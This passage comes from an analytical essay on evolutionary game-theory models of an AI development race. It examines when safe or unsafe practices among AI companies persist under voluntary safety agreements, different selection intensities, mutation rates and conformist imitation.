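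The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each further round has a 20% chance of being the last. The developer that has made more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, however narrow its lead. Only a developer that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which destroys everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe.

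When AS and AU are the only strategies allowed, the results resemble those for the 2020 model. Two AS developers earn 59 each over an average race, while an AU developer racing an AS developer earns 121.6 before the discount for risk. All-safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 0.515, and all-unsafe is an equilibrium when it is below 0.921, so both conventions are stable between these values.

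Once CAS is available, AS is not an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks that Fernández Domingos and Han study, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Against AS, a CAS developer gains half a step in the first round, takes precautions from then on because its rival does, and wins. Its average chance of a setback is about 12% when the maximum risk is 0.9 and just over 1% when it is 0.1. The table compares a lone AU developer with a lone CAS developer in a population of AS or CS, whose members earn 59.

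| Mutant and maximum risk | Payoff among AS | Payoff among CS |
|---|---|---|
| AU, 0.6 | 49 | 47 |
| CAS, 0.6 | 102 | 62 |
| AU, 0.9 | 12 | 12 |
| CAS, 0.9 | 97 | 47 |

At a maximum risk of 0.9, an AS convention can withstand AU developers making up as much as 97% of a large population, but it can't withstand even one CAS developer.

CS holds out better because it responds to its opponent's moves. In the second round, CS copies CAS's unsafe move while CAS copies CS's safe one, so CS catches up, and the two keep alternating. They tie if the race ends after an even number of rounds, and CAS wins by half a step if it ends after an odd number, but CAS also runs a setback risk of more than half the maximum. CS resists AU once the maximum risk exceeds 0.50 but resists CAS only above 0.65, so at 0.6 it would resist AU but not CAS.

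Fernández Domingos and Han accordingly find that AU and CAS are the equilibrium strategies at maximum risks of 0.1 and 0.6, and that CS is the only one at 0.9. In their long-run simulations with strong selection, AU is most common at maximum risks below 0.2, CAS between 0.2 and 0.6, and CS above 0.6.

Replacing AU with CAS barely affects safety, because two CAS developers playing each other are unsafe in every round. CAS displaces AU because it does better against the few safe developers that mutation introduces. Averaged over AS and CS rivals, CAS earns more than AU when the maximum risk is above about 0.22, which is close to the value at which CAS replaces AU in the simulations.

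A change from CAS to CS makes the industry safe, but whether it can happen depends on which unsafe strategy is common. CS can enter a CAS population when the maximum risk is above 0.61, but it can enter an AU population only when the maximum risk is above 0.76. The thresholds differ because CAS copies a safe move, which gives CS a chance to catch up, whereas AU never does. The paper treats AU and CAS as equivalent in equilibrium, which is correct at its three risk levels but not between 0.61 and 0.76.

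One weakness of the result at 0.9 is again the rule that losers bear no risk. CS can enter an AU population because it stays half a step behind and keeps its 16.6 for certain, while two AU developers expect 6.8 each. If CS faced the same risk as the winner, its expected payoff would be about 3.3, and AU would be an equilibrium too. The analysis is right for the experiment, since participants played under this rule, but a company that comes second with an unsafe system has no guarantee of escaping the risk.

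The other weakness is neutral drift. CS and AS still tie, so AS can spread through a CS population by chance. Once AS developers exceed about 24% of that population, CAS earns more than either, even at a maximum risk of 0.9. CS then recovers, because it does much better than CAS when CAS is common. This is the same cycle as in the long race, with CAS in place of AU.

### What the barriers leave untested

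CAS was not among the strategies in the 2020 model, but it is easy to add to the short race, and it removes the barriers calculated earlier for AS. In a race of 100 rounds, a CAS developer facing AS is unsafe once, finishes slightly ahead and takes the whole prize. Its chance of disaster is about a hundredth of $p_r$, so it earns nearly 1 in units of B/W, while its safe rivals earn 1/2. The safe convention therefore has no barrier against CAS at any disaster risk, even at levels where it could withstand an AU minority of 82%.

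Mutants that cut corners in some races and not in others are no more dangerous than AU, because they gain and risk the same as AU in each unsafe race. Mutants that cut corners for part of a race are much more dangerous, because they take only part of the risk but still get the whole prize if they win, under the winner-take-all rule.

CAS can gain from a half-step lead even though chance, talent or a rival's bad luck could easily outweigh it in a real race. With a disaster risk of 0.9, one unsafe round in 100 reduces CAS's expected prize by about 0.9%, so it gains if the lead raises its chance of winning from 50% to a little over 50.5%. The advantage disappears only if small leads make practically no difference to who wins.

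CS stops this mutant in the short race if the disaster risk is high enough, but it loses to a developer who takes precautions for 99 rounds and skips them in the last. CS has no later round in which to copy the move, so that developer finishes first at a hundredth of the usual risk. Once others do the same, a developer who skips precautions one round earlier would do even better. Fernández Domingos and Han's race partly avoids this problem because nobody knows which round will be the last. AI developers don't know exactly when their race will end either, though one that is close to a major result may know more than its rivals.

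An invasion barrier applies only to the mutant strategies it was calculated for. A figure such as 82% applies to developers who ignore precautions entirely. It does not cover developers who follow nearly all the precautions but skip one when it matters most, which is probably the more common temptation.

### Agreements that treat outsiders differently

CS developers fail in short races because they learn too late that their rivals are unsafe. Han and colleagues' model of voluntary safety commitments lets developers find this out before the race begins. Each developer decides whether to sign an agreement to take precautions, which takes effect only if both sign. Developers who refuse can develop unsafely without punishment, but those who sign and then skip the precautions may face a sanction that slows them down.

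| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | yes | safe, never punishes | unsafe |
| PS | yes | safe, punishes a rival who cheats | unsafe |
| AU-in | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| AS-out | no | does not arise | safe |
| AU-out | no | does not arise | unsafe |

PS resists AU-out at far lower disaster risks than AS resists AU. Two PS developers share the prize and earn 1/2 each, in units of B/W. When PS meets AU-out it knows that no agreement exists, so it cuts corners from the start, keeps pace and earns q/2, exactly as AU-out does. AU-out also earns q/2 against its own kind. If x is the share of AU-out and signing costs nothing, the average payoffs are

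$$f_{PS}=\frac{1-x}{2}+\frac{xq}{2},\qquad f_{AU\text{-}out}=\frac{q}{2}$$

PS is ahead whenever q is below 1 and at least some other developers sign. At s = 1.5, q is below 1 at any disaster risk above 0.33, a range that covers the whole dilemma zone and extends beyond it, and the barrier against AU-out is 100%. At a disaster risk of 0.6, an unconditional safe convention collapsed even with 99% support. If 70% of developers are PS and the rest are AU-out, PS developers earn 0.44 on average and AU-out developers earn 0.30.

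The same rule makes an unsafe industry much easier to reform. A lone AS developer loses every race against unsafe rivals, but a lone PS developer does as well as its rivals, and better once it meets another signatory. If signing has a cost, a few signatories have to appear together. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and a signing cost of 1 per round, the same as the cost of the precautions, about 5% of developers would have to sign together.

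However, PS developers act safely only with other signatories. If 70% of developers are signatories and 30% are AU-out, only 49% of races are between two signatories. Developers cut corners in the other 51%, exposing the public to unsafe development even though most companies have signed. The agreement makes the industry safe only as the outsiders join.

Developers who sign and then cheat are harder to stop. PS and AS-in earn the same while nobody cheats, so a population can drift from PS to AS-in just as it drifts from CS to AS. AS-in resists AU-in no better than AS resists AU, because it stays safe throughout the race and loses. Han and colleagues call AS-in a *second-order free-rider* because it benefits when other developers punish cheats but does not punish them itself.

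How well PS copes with cheats depends on how much speed the punisher loses. In Han and colleagues' model, a sanction reduces the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher loses only 0.3 of its own speed, it continues at 0.7 and wins the race. If it also loses 1, it stops and the cheat wins slowly. At a disaster risk of 0.6, that slow victory is worth 0.2 to the cheat, less than the 0.5 it would get by keeping its promise, so a lone cheat still cannot invade. But PS then earns nothing against cheats and has difficulty displacing them once they are common. In the simulations, inefficient punishment lets some AU-in developers survive.

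Han and colleagues report that AU-out is the most common strategy when the disaster risk is low, PS in the first part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. The success of AS-out is hard to reconcile with their description of the strategies. PS is unsafe towards every non-signatory, including a careful one, so it takes the whole prize from AS-out and should be more likely to replace AS-out than to be replaced by it. This discrepancy has little effect on the predicted level of safety, because an industry made up entirely of either strategy takes precautions.

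An alternative to the voluntary agreement is to punish all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised to be safe. If punishing harms the punisher little and the target a lot, this suppresses unsafe development even at low disaster risks, where developers would earn more by being unsafe. If punishing harms the punisher more, unsafe development remains common in much of the dilemma zone. Voluntary agreements do better in both cases, because AU-out escapes punishment at low risk and loses to PS at higher risk.

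An institution can also punish violators. Developers then don't have to punish each other, so the model no longer includes PS or the drift from punishers to free-riders. Han and colleagues find similar results with this version, though a weaker sanction is less effective in the dilemma zone. The institution has to recognise a violation during the race and be able to slow the violator down, which is hard if the signatories are in different countries.

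In none of the five strategies does a developer sign the agreement, comply for 99 rounds and cheat in the last. Such a developer would win the prize at almost no risk of disaster, and a sanction that only reduces its speed would come too late. To deter it, an agreement would need a way to take back the prize after the race, or inspections strict enough near the finish to prevent the unsafe final step.

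## Selection intensity and mutation rate

The selection intensity β and the mutation rate μ in the race models have no obvious counterpart in a company's accounts. Most of the examples so far have used a β of 0.1 or 0.01 and assumed that mutations are too rare to overlap. With other values, the same payoffs can produce a safe convention that is almost impossible to overturn, or no safe convention.

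### β has no meaning apart from the payoffs

In the copying formula, β multiplies a difference in payoff, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every payoff. The strength of selection therefore depends on both β and the size of the payoff differences.

With β = 0.1, a developer in a short race, where the prize is worth 100 per round, copies a rival who earns 50 more with probability 0.993. In a long race, where payoffs are near 1, a developer copies a rival who earns a whole point more with probability 0.525, barely above chance. Comparing short and long races at the same β therefore changes both the source of the payoffs and how strongly developers respond to differences in them. β times the typical payoff is 10 in the short race and 0.1 in the long one, so β would have to be about 10 in the long race to give the same strength of selection as in the short race at β = 0.1.

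A weak influence of payoffs on each decision can add up across a population, so Wu and colleagues, like Traulsen and Hauert, measure the strength of selection by β times the population size. For 100 developers in a long race, with payoffs near 1, that product is 10. This is why always-unsafe developers could hold 96% of the long-run distribution against unconditionally safe developers in that race, although each copying decision was close to random.

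The papers also count payoffs differently. Han and colleagues average them per round, while Fernández Domingos and Han add them up over a whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han use a reference value of β = 2 and a prize of 100, so β times the prize is 200, which is 20 times the figure for the short races in the 2020 paper. At β = 2, a developer who sees a rival earn 5 more points copies it with a probability above 0.9999.

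The results also depend on the shape of the copying rule. *Universality of weak selection* shows that many processes agree closely when β is rescaled, but it also identifies some for which weak-selection results such as the one-third law do not hold.

*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) suggests two readings of weak selection, or low β: the game has small effects, or it is one of many factors that determine success. An AI company's success also depends on its staff, funding and computing power. If these hide the effect of its safety practices, rivals will have trouble learning from its results, and β will be low.

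### Two strategies keep their ranking

With two strategies, it follows from the ratio of fixation probabilities that a larger β makes the outcome more lopsided without changing which strategy is ahead. The table gives the share of time that 100 developers spend in the safe convention when mutations are rare, for a disaster risk on either side of the risk-dominance threshold of 0.78. (Figures without attribution are again calculations from the 2020 payoff matrix, with a speed advantage of 1.5.)

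| β | β times B/W | Time safe at a disaster risk of 0.75 | Time safe at a disaster risk of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 41% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 1 part in $10^{15}$ | practically 100% |

A moderate difference in disaster risk has little effect on the outcome in the second row but determines it in the last. The boundary between the dilemma and compliance zones is sharp partly because of the chosen β.

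The ranking is stable, but the chance of an unsafe takeover can rise and then fall as β increases. At a disaster risk of 0.70, a lone unsafe developer among 100 has a 1% chance of taking over if copying is random. The chance is 1.8% with β = 0.01, 0.14% with β = 0.1, and about 3 in $10^{18}$ with β = 1. Weak selection helps the unsafe developer, as the one-third law predicts for a barrier of 18%, but stronger selection makes its initial disadvantage hard to overcome. Altrock and Traulsen show that, in the limit of very strong selection, a minority takes over if and only if it starts above the barrier.

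At this disaster risk, a higher β makes the safe convention harder to overturn, but it also reduces the share of time the industry spends there in the long run, because it makes the convention even harder to restore. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) finds that in games with two stable conventions, stronger selection makes a takeover quicker once it is under way but slows the population's approach to its long-run distribution. The long-run shares are therefore least informative about the next few decades when β is high, which is also when they most strongly favour one convention.

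Wu, García and colleagues prove that with two strategies and two players, the ranking of the strategies is the same at every selection intensity β, provided the probability of copying rises with the payoff difference. With three or more players, this still holds under the Fermi function, which the race models use, but they found a very similar S-shaped rule under which the ranking changes with β. The risk-dominance thresholds for races among three, five or ten developers therefore depend on the exact form of the copying rule, and nobody has evidence from AI companies about what that form is.

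### Three strategies can change places

When the model includes conditional safety, β can also affect the ranking. One example is the long race from the previous section, with a disaster risk of 0.4 and a 0.1 chance of detection in each round. The row for β = 0.1 shows Han and colleagues' result, and the other two rows come from the same payoffs.

| β | Conditionally safe (CS) | Always safe (AS) | Always unsafe (AU) |
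|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| 1 | 95% | 3.5% | 1.7% |

AU ranks second at the lowest selection intensity and last at the other two. Under weak selection, a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its results in pairwise contests. AU beats AS by about as much as it loses to CS, so it is near the average, while AS ties with CS and loses heavily to AU. Under stronger selection, the order in which strategies replace each other matters more. AU can hardly enter a CS population directly, so it can spread only after AS has drifted in, which happens at the same rate whatever β is.

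Wu, García and colleagues give a general explanation for such changes. Under strong selection, the population moves towards the risk-dominant strategy in each pair, while under weak selection the ranking depends on the sum over all pairs. With randomly drawn payoff matrices, they found at least one change of rank in about a quarter of games with three strategies, and the proportion rises quickly as the number of strategies grows. They also prove that the ranking can be the same under very weak and very strong selection but different in between, so testing only the two extremes can miss changes.

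One of their examples is relevant to safety agreements. In a game about contributing to a common fund, players can contribute, free-ride, or contribute and pay to punish free-riders. Weak selection favours the punishers most, but at moderate intensities the free-riders become the most common. If a model of punishment among AI developers reports its result at only one selection intensity β, the result could be different at another.

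### How rare mutations have to be

All the long-run shares above rely on the rare-mutation shortcut, which tracks only uniform populations, where everyone uses the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) justified this shortcut mathematically in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*. They considered processes in which developers, apart from mutation, only copy each other, so an unused strategy stays unused, and in which copying alone eventually makes the population uniform. If mutations are rare enough, such a population spends almost all its time in uniform states.

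A population of 100 developers can divide among four strategies in 176,851 ways, and the shortcut replaces these with four states.

*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) finds that for most two-strategy games among Z developers, the rare-mutation approximation is good if the mutation rate is below 1/(Z ln Z), which is about 0.2% for 100 developers and 12% for five. If each strategy does better when it is rare, so that the two coexist, the rate may have to be below $e^{-Z}/\sqrt{Z}$. For 100 developers that is about $4 \times 10^{-45}$, which is too low for any real industry.

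CS and AU form such a pair in the long race, where CS can coexist with a 19% share of AU at a disaster risk of 0.4. With β = 0.1, random copying among 100 developers soon ends the mixture. With β = 10, which gives the long race the same selection as the short one, the shortcut puts CS at 98% of the long-run distribution. But an AU mutant in a CS population would then usually spread to about 19% and stay there. If each developer reviews its practice four times a year, as in the earlier estimate of waiting times, the mixture would last for several million years on average, so the 98% figure would not describe the industry on any relevant timescale.

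The shortcut's error is less severe in the short race with AS and AU, where no mixture persists. It still overstates how long a safe convention lasts, because it leaves out cases where a new mutant appears before the previous one has taken over or died out.

*Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) compared weak-selection and weak-mutation approximations in simulations of its own examples. The qualitative conclusions from weak selection held when selection became stronger, but those from weak mutation were less robust. In the race papers, assumptions about the mutation rate μ therefore probably deserve at least as much scrutiny as assumptions about the selection intensity β.

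### The ranking survives frequent mutation

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, prove that with two strategies, the same one is more abundant at every mutation rate and selection intensity. Abundance here means a strategy's average share of the population over the long run, which is well defined even when the population is rarely uniform.

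The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose the payoffs are exactly at the risk-dominance boundary for a finite population. Then each strategy has the same payoff lead over the other when it has j users. Swapping the strategies' names therefore changes nothing, so both must have the same average share. Raising either payoff of one strategy can only increase its average share, which determines which strategy has the larger share on each side of the boundary.

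The symmetry requires mutations to be equally likely in both directions. It also requires a strategy's payoff advantage to change linearly with the mix of strategies, which is true of races between two developers but not of larger ones. For example, with five developers per race and a disaster risk of 0.96, rare mutations favour safety by more than 1,000 to one. Frequent mutations instead keep the population near an even split, where an unsafe developer earns 0.023 in units of B/W and a safe one earns 0.013, so unsafe development becomes more common.

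### The mutation rate at which a safe convention disappears

A ranking of averages leaves open whether a safe convention can exist at all. To answer that, add mutation to the equation for a very large population. Suppose that at each review a developer, with probability μ, picks one of the two practices at random and otherwise compares itself with a rival as before. (Half of the random picks leave the practice unchanged.) If x is the unsafe share, the copying and mutation probabilities that Antal, Nowak and Traulsen use give

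$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-\mu)\,x(1-x)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta(f_U-f_S)}{2}\right)+\mu\left(\frac12-x\right)$$

This is a form of the *replicator–mutator equation*. The first term represents copying, and the second represents mutation, which pulls the population towards an even split. When few developers are unsafe, mutation increases their number and copying reduces it.

At a disaster risk of 0.70, with β times B/W equal to 10, the balance between the two is as follows.

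| μ | Unsafe share at which a safe industry settles | Unsafe share beyond which the convention collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 2.5% | none | always collapses |

As the mutation rate μ rises, the settling point and the barrier move closer together, and they meet at an unsafe share of roughly 10% when μ reaches about 2.46%. Above that rate, copying cannot remove unsafe developers as fast as mutation supplies them, so the unsafe share rises to about 98% even without an unusual cluster of unsafe developers.

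In an industry of 100 developers with four reviews a year, a μ of 2.46% means that only about five developers a year change their practice for reasons unrelated to a rival's success. A real population of 100 would also lose the safe convention at somewhat lower mutation rates, since chance can carry the share of unsafe developers from a settling point of 6% past a barrier of 14%.

The critical rate depends heavily on the disaster risk:

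| Disaster risk | Convention that disappears | Critical μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | safe | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | safe | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | safe | 15% |
| 0.85 | unsafe | 9% |
| 0.90 | unsafe | 3.5% |

When disaster risk is below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.78, frequent mutation destroys the safe convention and leaves only the unsafe one. Above the threshold, mutation favours safety. At a disaster risk of 0.90 and the same β, if mutations are rare, it takes thousands of years before a lone safe developer converts an unsafe industry of 100. With μ above 3.5%, enough developers try precautions at the same time to pass the 18% barrier, and the unsafe convention collapses on its own. Experimentation could therefore produce within years the safe outcome that is expected in the compliance zone in the long run.

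The critical mutation rate also depends on the selection intensity, β. At a disaster risk of 0.70, it rises from 0.25% when β times B/W is 1 to 16% when β times B/W is 100. The safe state exists only if copying outpaces mutation, and β affects the speed of copying. Wu, García and colleagues note that β only changes the speed of evolution in an infinitely large population, which holds when there is no mutation.

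### The list of strategies acts as a bias

Mutation in these models usually means picking a strategy at random from a list, so the modeller's list affects what mutation does. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, make it possible to calculate how much. For n strategies under weak selection, let $a_{ki}$ be what strategy k earns against strategy i. They define

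$$L_k=\frac1n\sum_i\left(a_{kk}+a_{ki}-a_{ik}-a_{ii}\right),\qquad H_k=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(a_{kj}-a_{ij}\right)$$

and show that strategy k has more than its equal share 1/n when

$$L_k+Z\mu H_k>0$$

$L_k$ is the sum of the risk-dominance comparisons between strategy k and each other strategy, and it determines the result when mutations are rare. When mutations are frequent, the result depends on $H_k$, which compares k's payoff with the average payoff when all strategies are equally common.

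Apply this to a short race with AS, CS and AU, treating AS and CS as equivalent because they earn almost the same. The condition for AU becomes

$$\left(q-\frac13\right)+Z\mu\,\frac{5q-2}{9}>0$$

With rare mutations AU has more than a third of the population when q is above 1/3, and with frequent mutations only when q is above 2/5. In terms of disaster risk, the boundary moves from 0.78 to 0.73. At a risk of 0.75 the answer changes when Zμ reaches 3, or a mutation rate of 3% for 100 developers. (That is for the reproduction process in the paper. Under the race model's rule the rate is about half as high, because only about half of all comparisons lead to copying when selection is weak.)

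Two of the three strategies are safe, so random picks keep two thirds of the population safe even though the developers' incentives have not changed. An unsafe developer then finds more rivals to exploit, but also faces more competition for its equal share from strategies that protect each other. Adding a second unsafe strategy would shift the result again.

The same effect appears in Fernández Domingos and Han's model, which has two strategies that start safe (AS and CS) and two that start unsafe (AU and CAS). They varied β and μ separately for 100 developers. With μ = 1/Z, raising β concentrates the population on one strategy, which is again AU, CAS or CS depending on the maximum risk. When β is above 1, the predictions change little over a large range of μ. With β fixed at 2, raising μ spreads the population evenly over the four strategies, and lowering it restores the earlier order. When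 they removed each strategy in turn, the population stayed mostly near the same strategies even with β = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, and AS was negligible throughout.

If all four strategies are equally common, exactly half of all moves across the 16 possible pairings are unsafe, whatever the level of risk. Noise therefore pulls the predicted frequency of unsafe development towards 50%, whether it would otherwise be higher or lower. At a maximum risk of 0.9, strong selection with rare mutation predicts almost no unsafe development, but a noisy population with the same payoffs could be close to half unsafe. This affects how to interpret the experiment, because the values that best fit the participants' choices, β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05, are much noisier than the reference values.

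### Who the mutants are

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen expect mutation to be frequent in social settings because people often try new strategies. In an AI industry, a mutation could be a laboratory's experiment with lighter or stricter review, a new chief executive with different priorities, or a start-up replacing a failed company. The models treat all three as independent random choices. But a repealed law or a public accident can change many developers' practices at once, and a founder usually has a reason for choosing a practice.

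Kandori, Mailath and Rob's count of mutations assumes that the mutation rate is the same in every state of the population. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996), James Bergin and Barton Lipman let the rate vary with the state and proved that a suitable choice of rates can then select any stable convention, whatever the payoffs.

In the race model, a small change in the assumptions about mutation can reverse which convention prevails. At a disaster risk of 0.80, an industry of 100 developers leaves the safe convention after 57 simultaneous mutations and the unsafe one after 44. If every mutation has the same small probability ε, the probabilities of leaving are roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{57}$ and $\varepsilon^{44}$, so the industry spends nearly all its time safe. If instead lapses in a safe industry still have probability ε, but a developer in an unsafe industry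 adopts precautions unprompted with probability only $\varepsilon^2$, the probability of leaving the unsafe convention falls to about $\varepsilon^{88}$. The industry then spends nearly all its time unsafe.

Such a difference is easy to imagine, because a safe developer can become unsafe through neglect, while an unsafe developer that takes precautions when others don't gives up the race. The difference could also run the other way, if accidents in an unsafe industry make developers there more willing to change.

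One reply is that a constant bias does much less damage than rates of different orders. Suppose that nine of every ten newcomers are unsafe, whatever the state of the industry. With rare mutations, this divides the ratio of safe to unsafe time by nine. At a disaster risk of 0.80 and β = 0.01, the share of time spent safe falls from 90% to 49%. At β = 0.1, the ratio without the bias is about two billion to one, so dividing it by nine makes no practical difference.

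In another reply, published in 2002, Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull treat mutations as mistakes that players can make rarer through effort. Mistakes hurt players in either convention, so players have reason to control them in both, and the two mistake rates shrink at comparable speeds. This restores the selection of the risk-dominant convention in games with two players and two strategies. Lawrence Blume reached the related conclusion in 2003 that the key condition is symmetric noise, meaning that only payoffs make the noise differ between the two strategies.

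These replies apply best to mistakes. A company that neglects a safety test by accident fits van Damme and Weibull's account, but investors who fund a new laboratory because it promises to move faster are not making a mistake they would try to avoid. The bias among entrants has to be measured, because neither theory gives its value.

The equation for a large population gives a rough estimate of how much the bias matters when entry is frequent. If m is the share of newcomers who are unsafe, m replaces the 1/2 in the mutation term. At a disaster risk of 0.70 and β times B/W of 10, the critical μ falls from 2.5% to 1.25% when m rises from one half to nine tenths. With 100 developers and four reviews a year, five replacements a year would then be enough to end the safe convention. The bias also removes the benefit of experimentation at high risk. At a disaster risk of 0.90, if only 10% of newcomers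 are safe, no amount of turnover can move an unsafe industry past the 18% barrier.

At a disaster risk of 0.70, a mostly safe industry remains stable at any rate of turnover if fewer than 18% of newcomers are unsafe, because even an industry made up entirely of newcomers would be below the barrier. Regulators could therefore protect the convention without slowing entry by setting a safety requirement that keeps the unsafe share of new entrants below 18%, provided that existing companies do not start to lapse on their own.

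## Copying the successful versus copying the majority

Every test so far has assumed that developers copy rivals who earn more. But a developer may know what most others do while knowing little about how a rival's safety practices affect its earnings. If developers copy the majority instead, a lone unsafe developer's practice will have trouble spreading, however much that developer earns.

### Conformity and random copying

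Researchers define "conformity" in several ways. According to *Conformity in mate choice*, the most widespread definition is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's from 1985, in which learners are *disproportionately* likely to adopt the most common variant around them. People who copy at random also tend to adopt common practices, but only in proportion to how common those practices are. If 80% of developers are safe and each copies a randomly chosen rival, about 80% will still be safe afterwards. With conformist imitation, the share would rise above 80%.

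To put this into the race model, let x be the share of developers who use the role model's practice. A conformist copies the role model with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(2x-1)}}$$

where κ sets the strength of the pull towards the majority. At κ = 0, copying is random. Suppose that 80% of developers are safe and κ is 2. Out of 100 reviews, about 16 pair an unsafe developer with a safe role model, and 16 pair a safe developer with an unsafe one. Random copying would make eight developers switch in each direction. With conformist copying, about 12 switch to safety and four switch away from it.

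Between races, a conformist adopts the industry's usual practice. This differs from the copying in conditional strategies such as CS, which respond to one rival during a race.

### Two ways to combine the rules

Developers probably pay attention to both success and popularity. One way to model this is to let a developer follow the majority in a fraction α of its reviews and compare payoffs in the rest. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) uses this mixed rule, with an S-shaped copying curve for each kind of learning.

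The alternative is an additive rule, in which both considerations enter every decision. Developer A then copies B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[\beta(f_B-f_A)+\kappa(2x_B-1)\right]}}$$

where $x_B$ is the share of developers who use B's practice. The majority term works like an extra payoff for doing what others do. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, published in 2025, describes conformity in the same way. People in its model gain satisfaction in proportion to the share of their social partners who agree with them. If they meet at random, the gain from holding one view instead of the other is a constant times 2x − 1.

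At β = 0.1, a κ of 1 has the same effect as an extra payoff of 10 per round for following a nearly universal practice. In a short race, 10 is a tenth of the prize per round.

If payoffs and popularity both have only a slight influence, the mixed rule behaves like the additive one with β reduced to (1 − α)β and κ reduced to ακ. The two rules can differ under strong selection.

### How much conformity a safe convention needs

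At a disaster risk of 0.6, the safe convention is not an ESS when developers compare only payoffs. A lone unsafe developer earns q = 0.6 in units of B/W, and its safe rivals earn 1/2. Under the additive rule, its advantage in the exponent is β(B/W)(q − 1/2), while the majority term is −κ because almost nobody shares its practice. Copying therefore works against it when

$$\kappa>\beta\,\frac{B}{W}\left(q-\frac12\right)$$

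At Han and colleagues' usual values the right-hand side is 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1. (This and the other results without attribution are calculations from the 2020 payoff matrix in its reduced form.)

The same terms give the barrier. With x now the share of unsafe developers, the two practices are equally likely to spread when

$$x^*=\frac{\kappa-\beta\frac{B}{W}\left(q-\frac12\right)}{2\kappa+\frac{\beta}{2}\frac{B}{W}(1-q)}$$

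At κ = 0 this reduces to the earlier barrier formula. The table shows how conformity protects a safe convention at a disaster risk of 0.6.

| κ | Unsafe share that a very large population withstands | Chance that one unsafe developer converts 100 | Chance that one unsafe developer converts five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.013 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.00006 | 0.72 |
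| 3 | 25% | about 1 in 100 billion | 0.58 |

A κ of 2 is not extreme, since a developer would still copy an almost unknown practice 12% of the time if payoffs were equal. But the bias applies at every step of a takeover, so in a population of 100 it adds up to a very large obstacle.

In an industry of five, conformity protects the safe convention much less. A lone unsafe developer makes up 20% of the industry, so it faces a weaker pull to conform, and it has only four others to convert. Its payoff lead is also larger because it wins the prize in a quarter of each rival's races. Copying would work against it from the start only if κ exceeded 3.75.

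Conformity also has to be stronger to stop the CAS strategy, which skips precautions in the first round and then copies its rival. CAS earns almost 1 among safe developers, so κ must exceed about 5 even in a large population. This assumes that other developers notice the single unsafe round and count CAS as a different practice. If they count CAS as safe, conformity doesn't protect against it. Conformists who observe only behaviour also can't stop the drift from CS to AS in a safe industry, because the two strategies act alike there.

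### The same protection for an unsafe convention

The majority term favours whichever practice is already common. If j of the Z developers are unsafe, it contributes κ(2j/Z − 1) to the spread of unsafe practice. Over a complete takeover, these contributions cancel:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{Z-1}\kappa\left(\frac{2j}{Z}-1\right)=0$$

Conformity hinders the unsafe developers while they are the minority and helps them by an equal amount once they are the majority. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends only on the total effect over the whole takeover, so under the additive rule conformity doesn't change which strategy is risk-dominant. It does make takeovers in both directions less likely, by the same factor, because newcomers must get through the half that hinders them first.

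With 100 developers and a disaster risk of 0.6, a κ of 2 makes either takeover about 10,000 times less likely. On the timescale used earlier for waiting times, a safe industry would last about 40,000 years on average instead of four. If mutations are rare, the long-run share of time the industry spends safe would not change.

The same inertia protects an unsafe industry. At a disaster risk of 0.9, payoff-based imitation favours safety once 18% of developers are safe. At κ = 3, the required share is 37%, so a regulator would have to persuade about twice as many developers before the rest followed. The safe convention's barrier, the share of unsafe developers needed to overturn it, falls from 82% to 63% because conformity favours unsafe practice once most developers are unsafe. As κ rises, every barrier moves towards 50%.

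Conformity also makes conventions less sensitive to turnover. At a disaster risk of 0.70, payoff-based imitation cannot maintain a safe convention once the mutation rate exceeds 2.5%, but a κ of 2 raises that limit to about 22%. At a disaster risk of 0.90, the same κ raises the mutation rate needed to break up an unsafe convention from 3.5% to about 21%. Whether conformity is good for safety therefore depends mostly on what developers were doing when it took hold.

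### Where the balance fails

The exact cancellation depends on the additive rule. Under the mixed rule, developers ignore payoffs in the reviews where they follow the majority, however large the payoff difference. At a disaster risk of 0.6 and the usual selection intensity, copying works against a lone unsafe developer at κ = 2 if the others follow the majority in more than 38% of reviews. This threshold falls to 32% if they never copy a minority practice in those reviews.

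Even these percentages depend on the form of the payoff rule. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009) assume that the chance of copying a neighbour is proportional to how much more the neighbour earns, and is zero if the neighbour earns less. With the race payoffs at the same disaster risk, the safe convention is stable under their equation for a large population if one review in seven is conformist.

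In races between two developers, the mixed rule can change how strongly the long run favours a convention but not which one it favours. The majority bias in a population with j unsafe developers is equal and opposite to the bias in one with Z − j, so these biases cancel across the pair. The payoff leads add up to the same total for every such pair, and that total always favours the risk-dominant practice.

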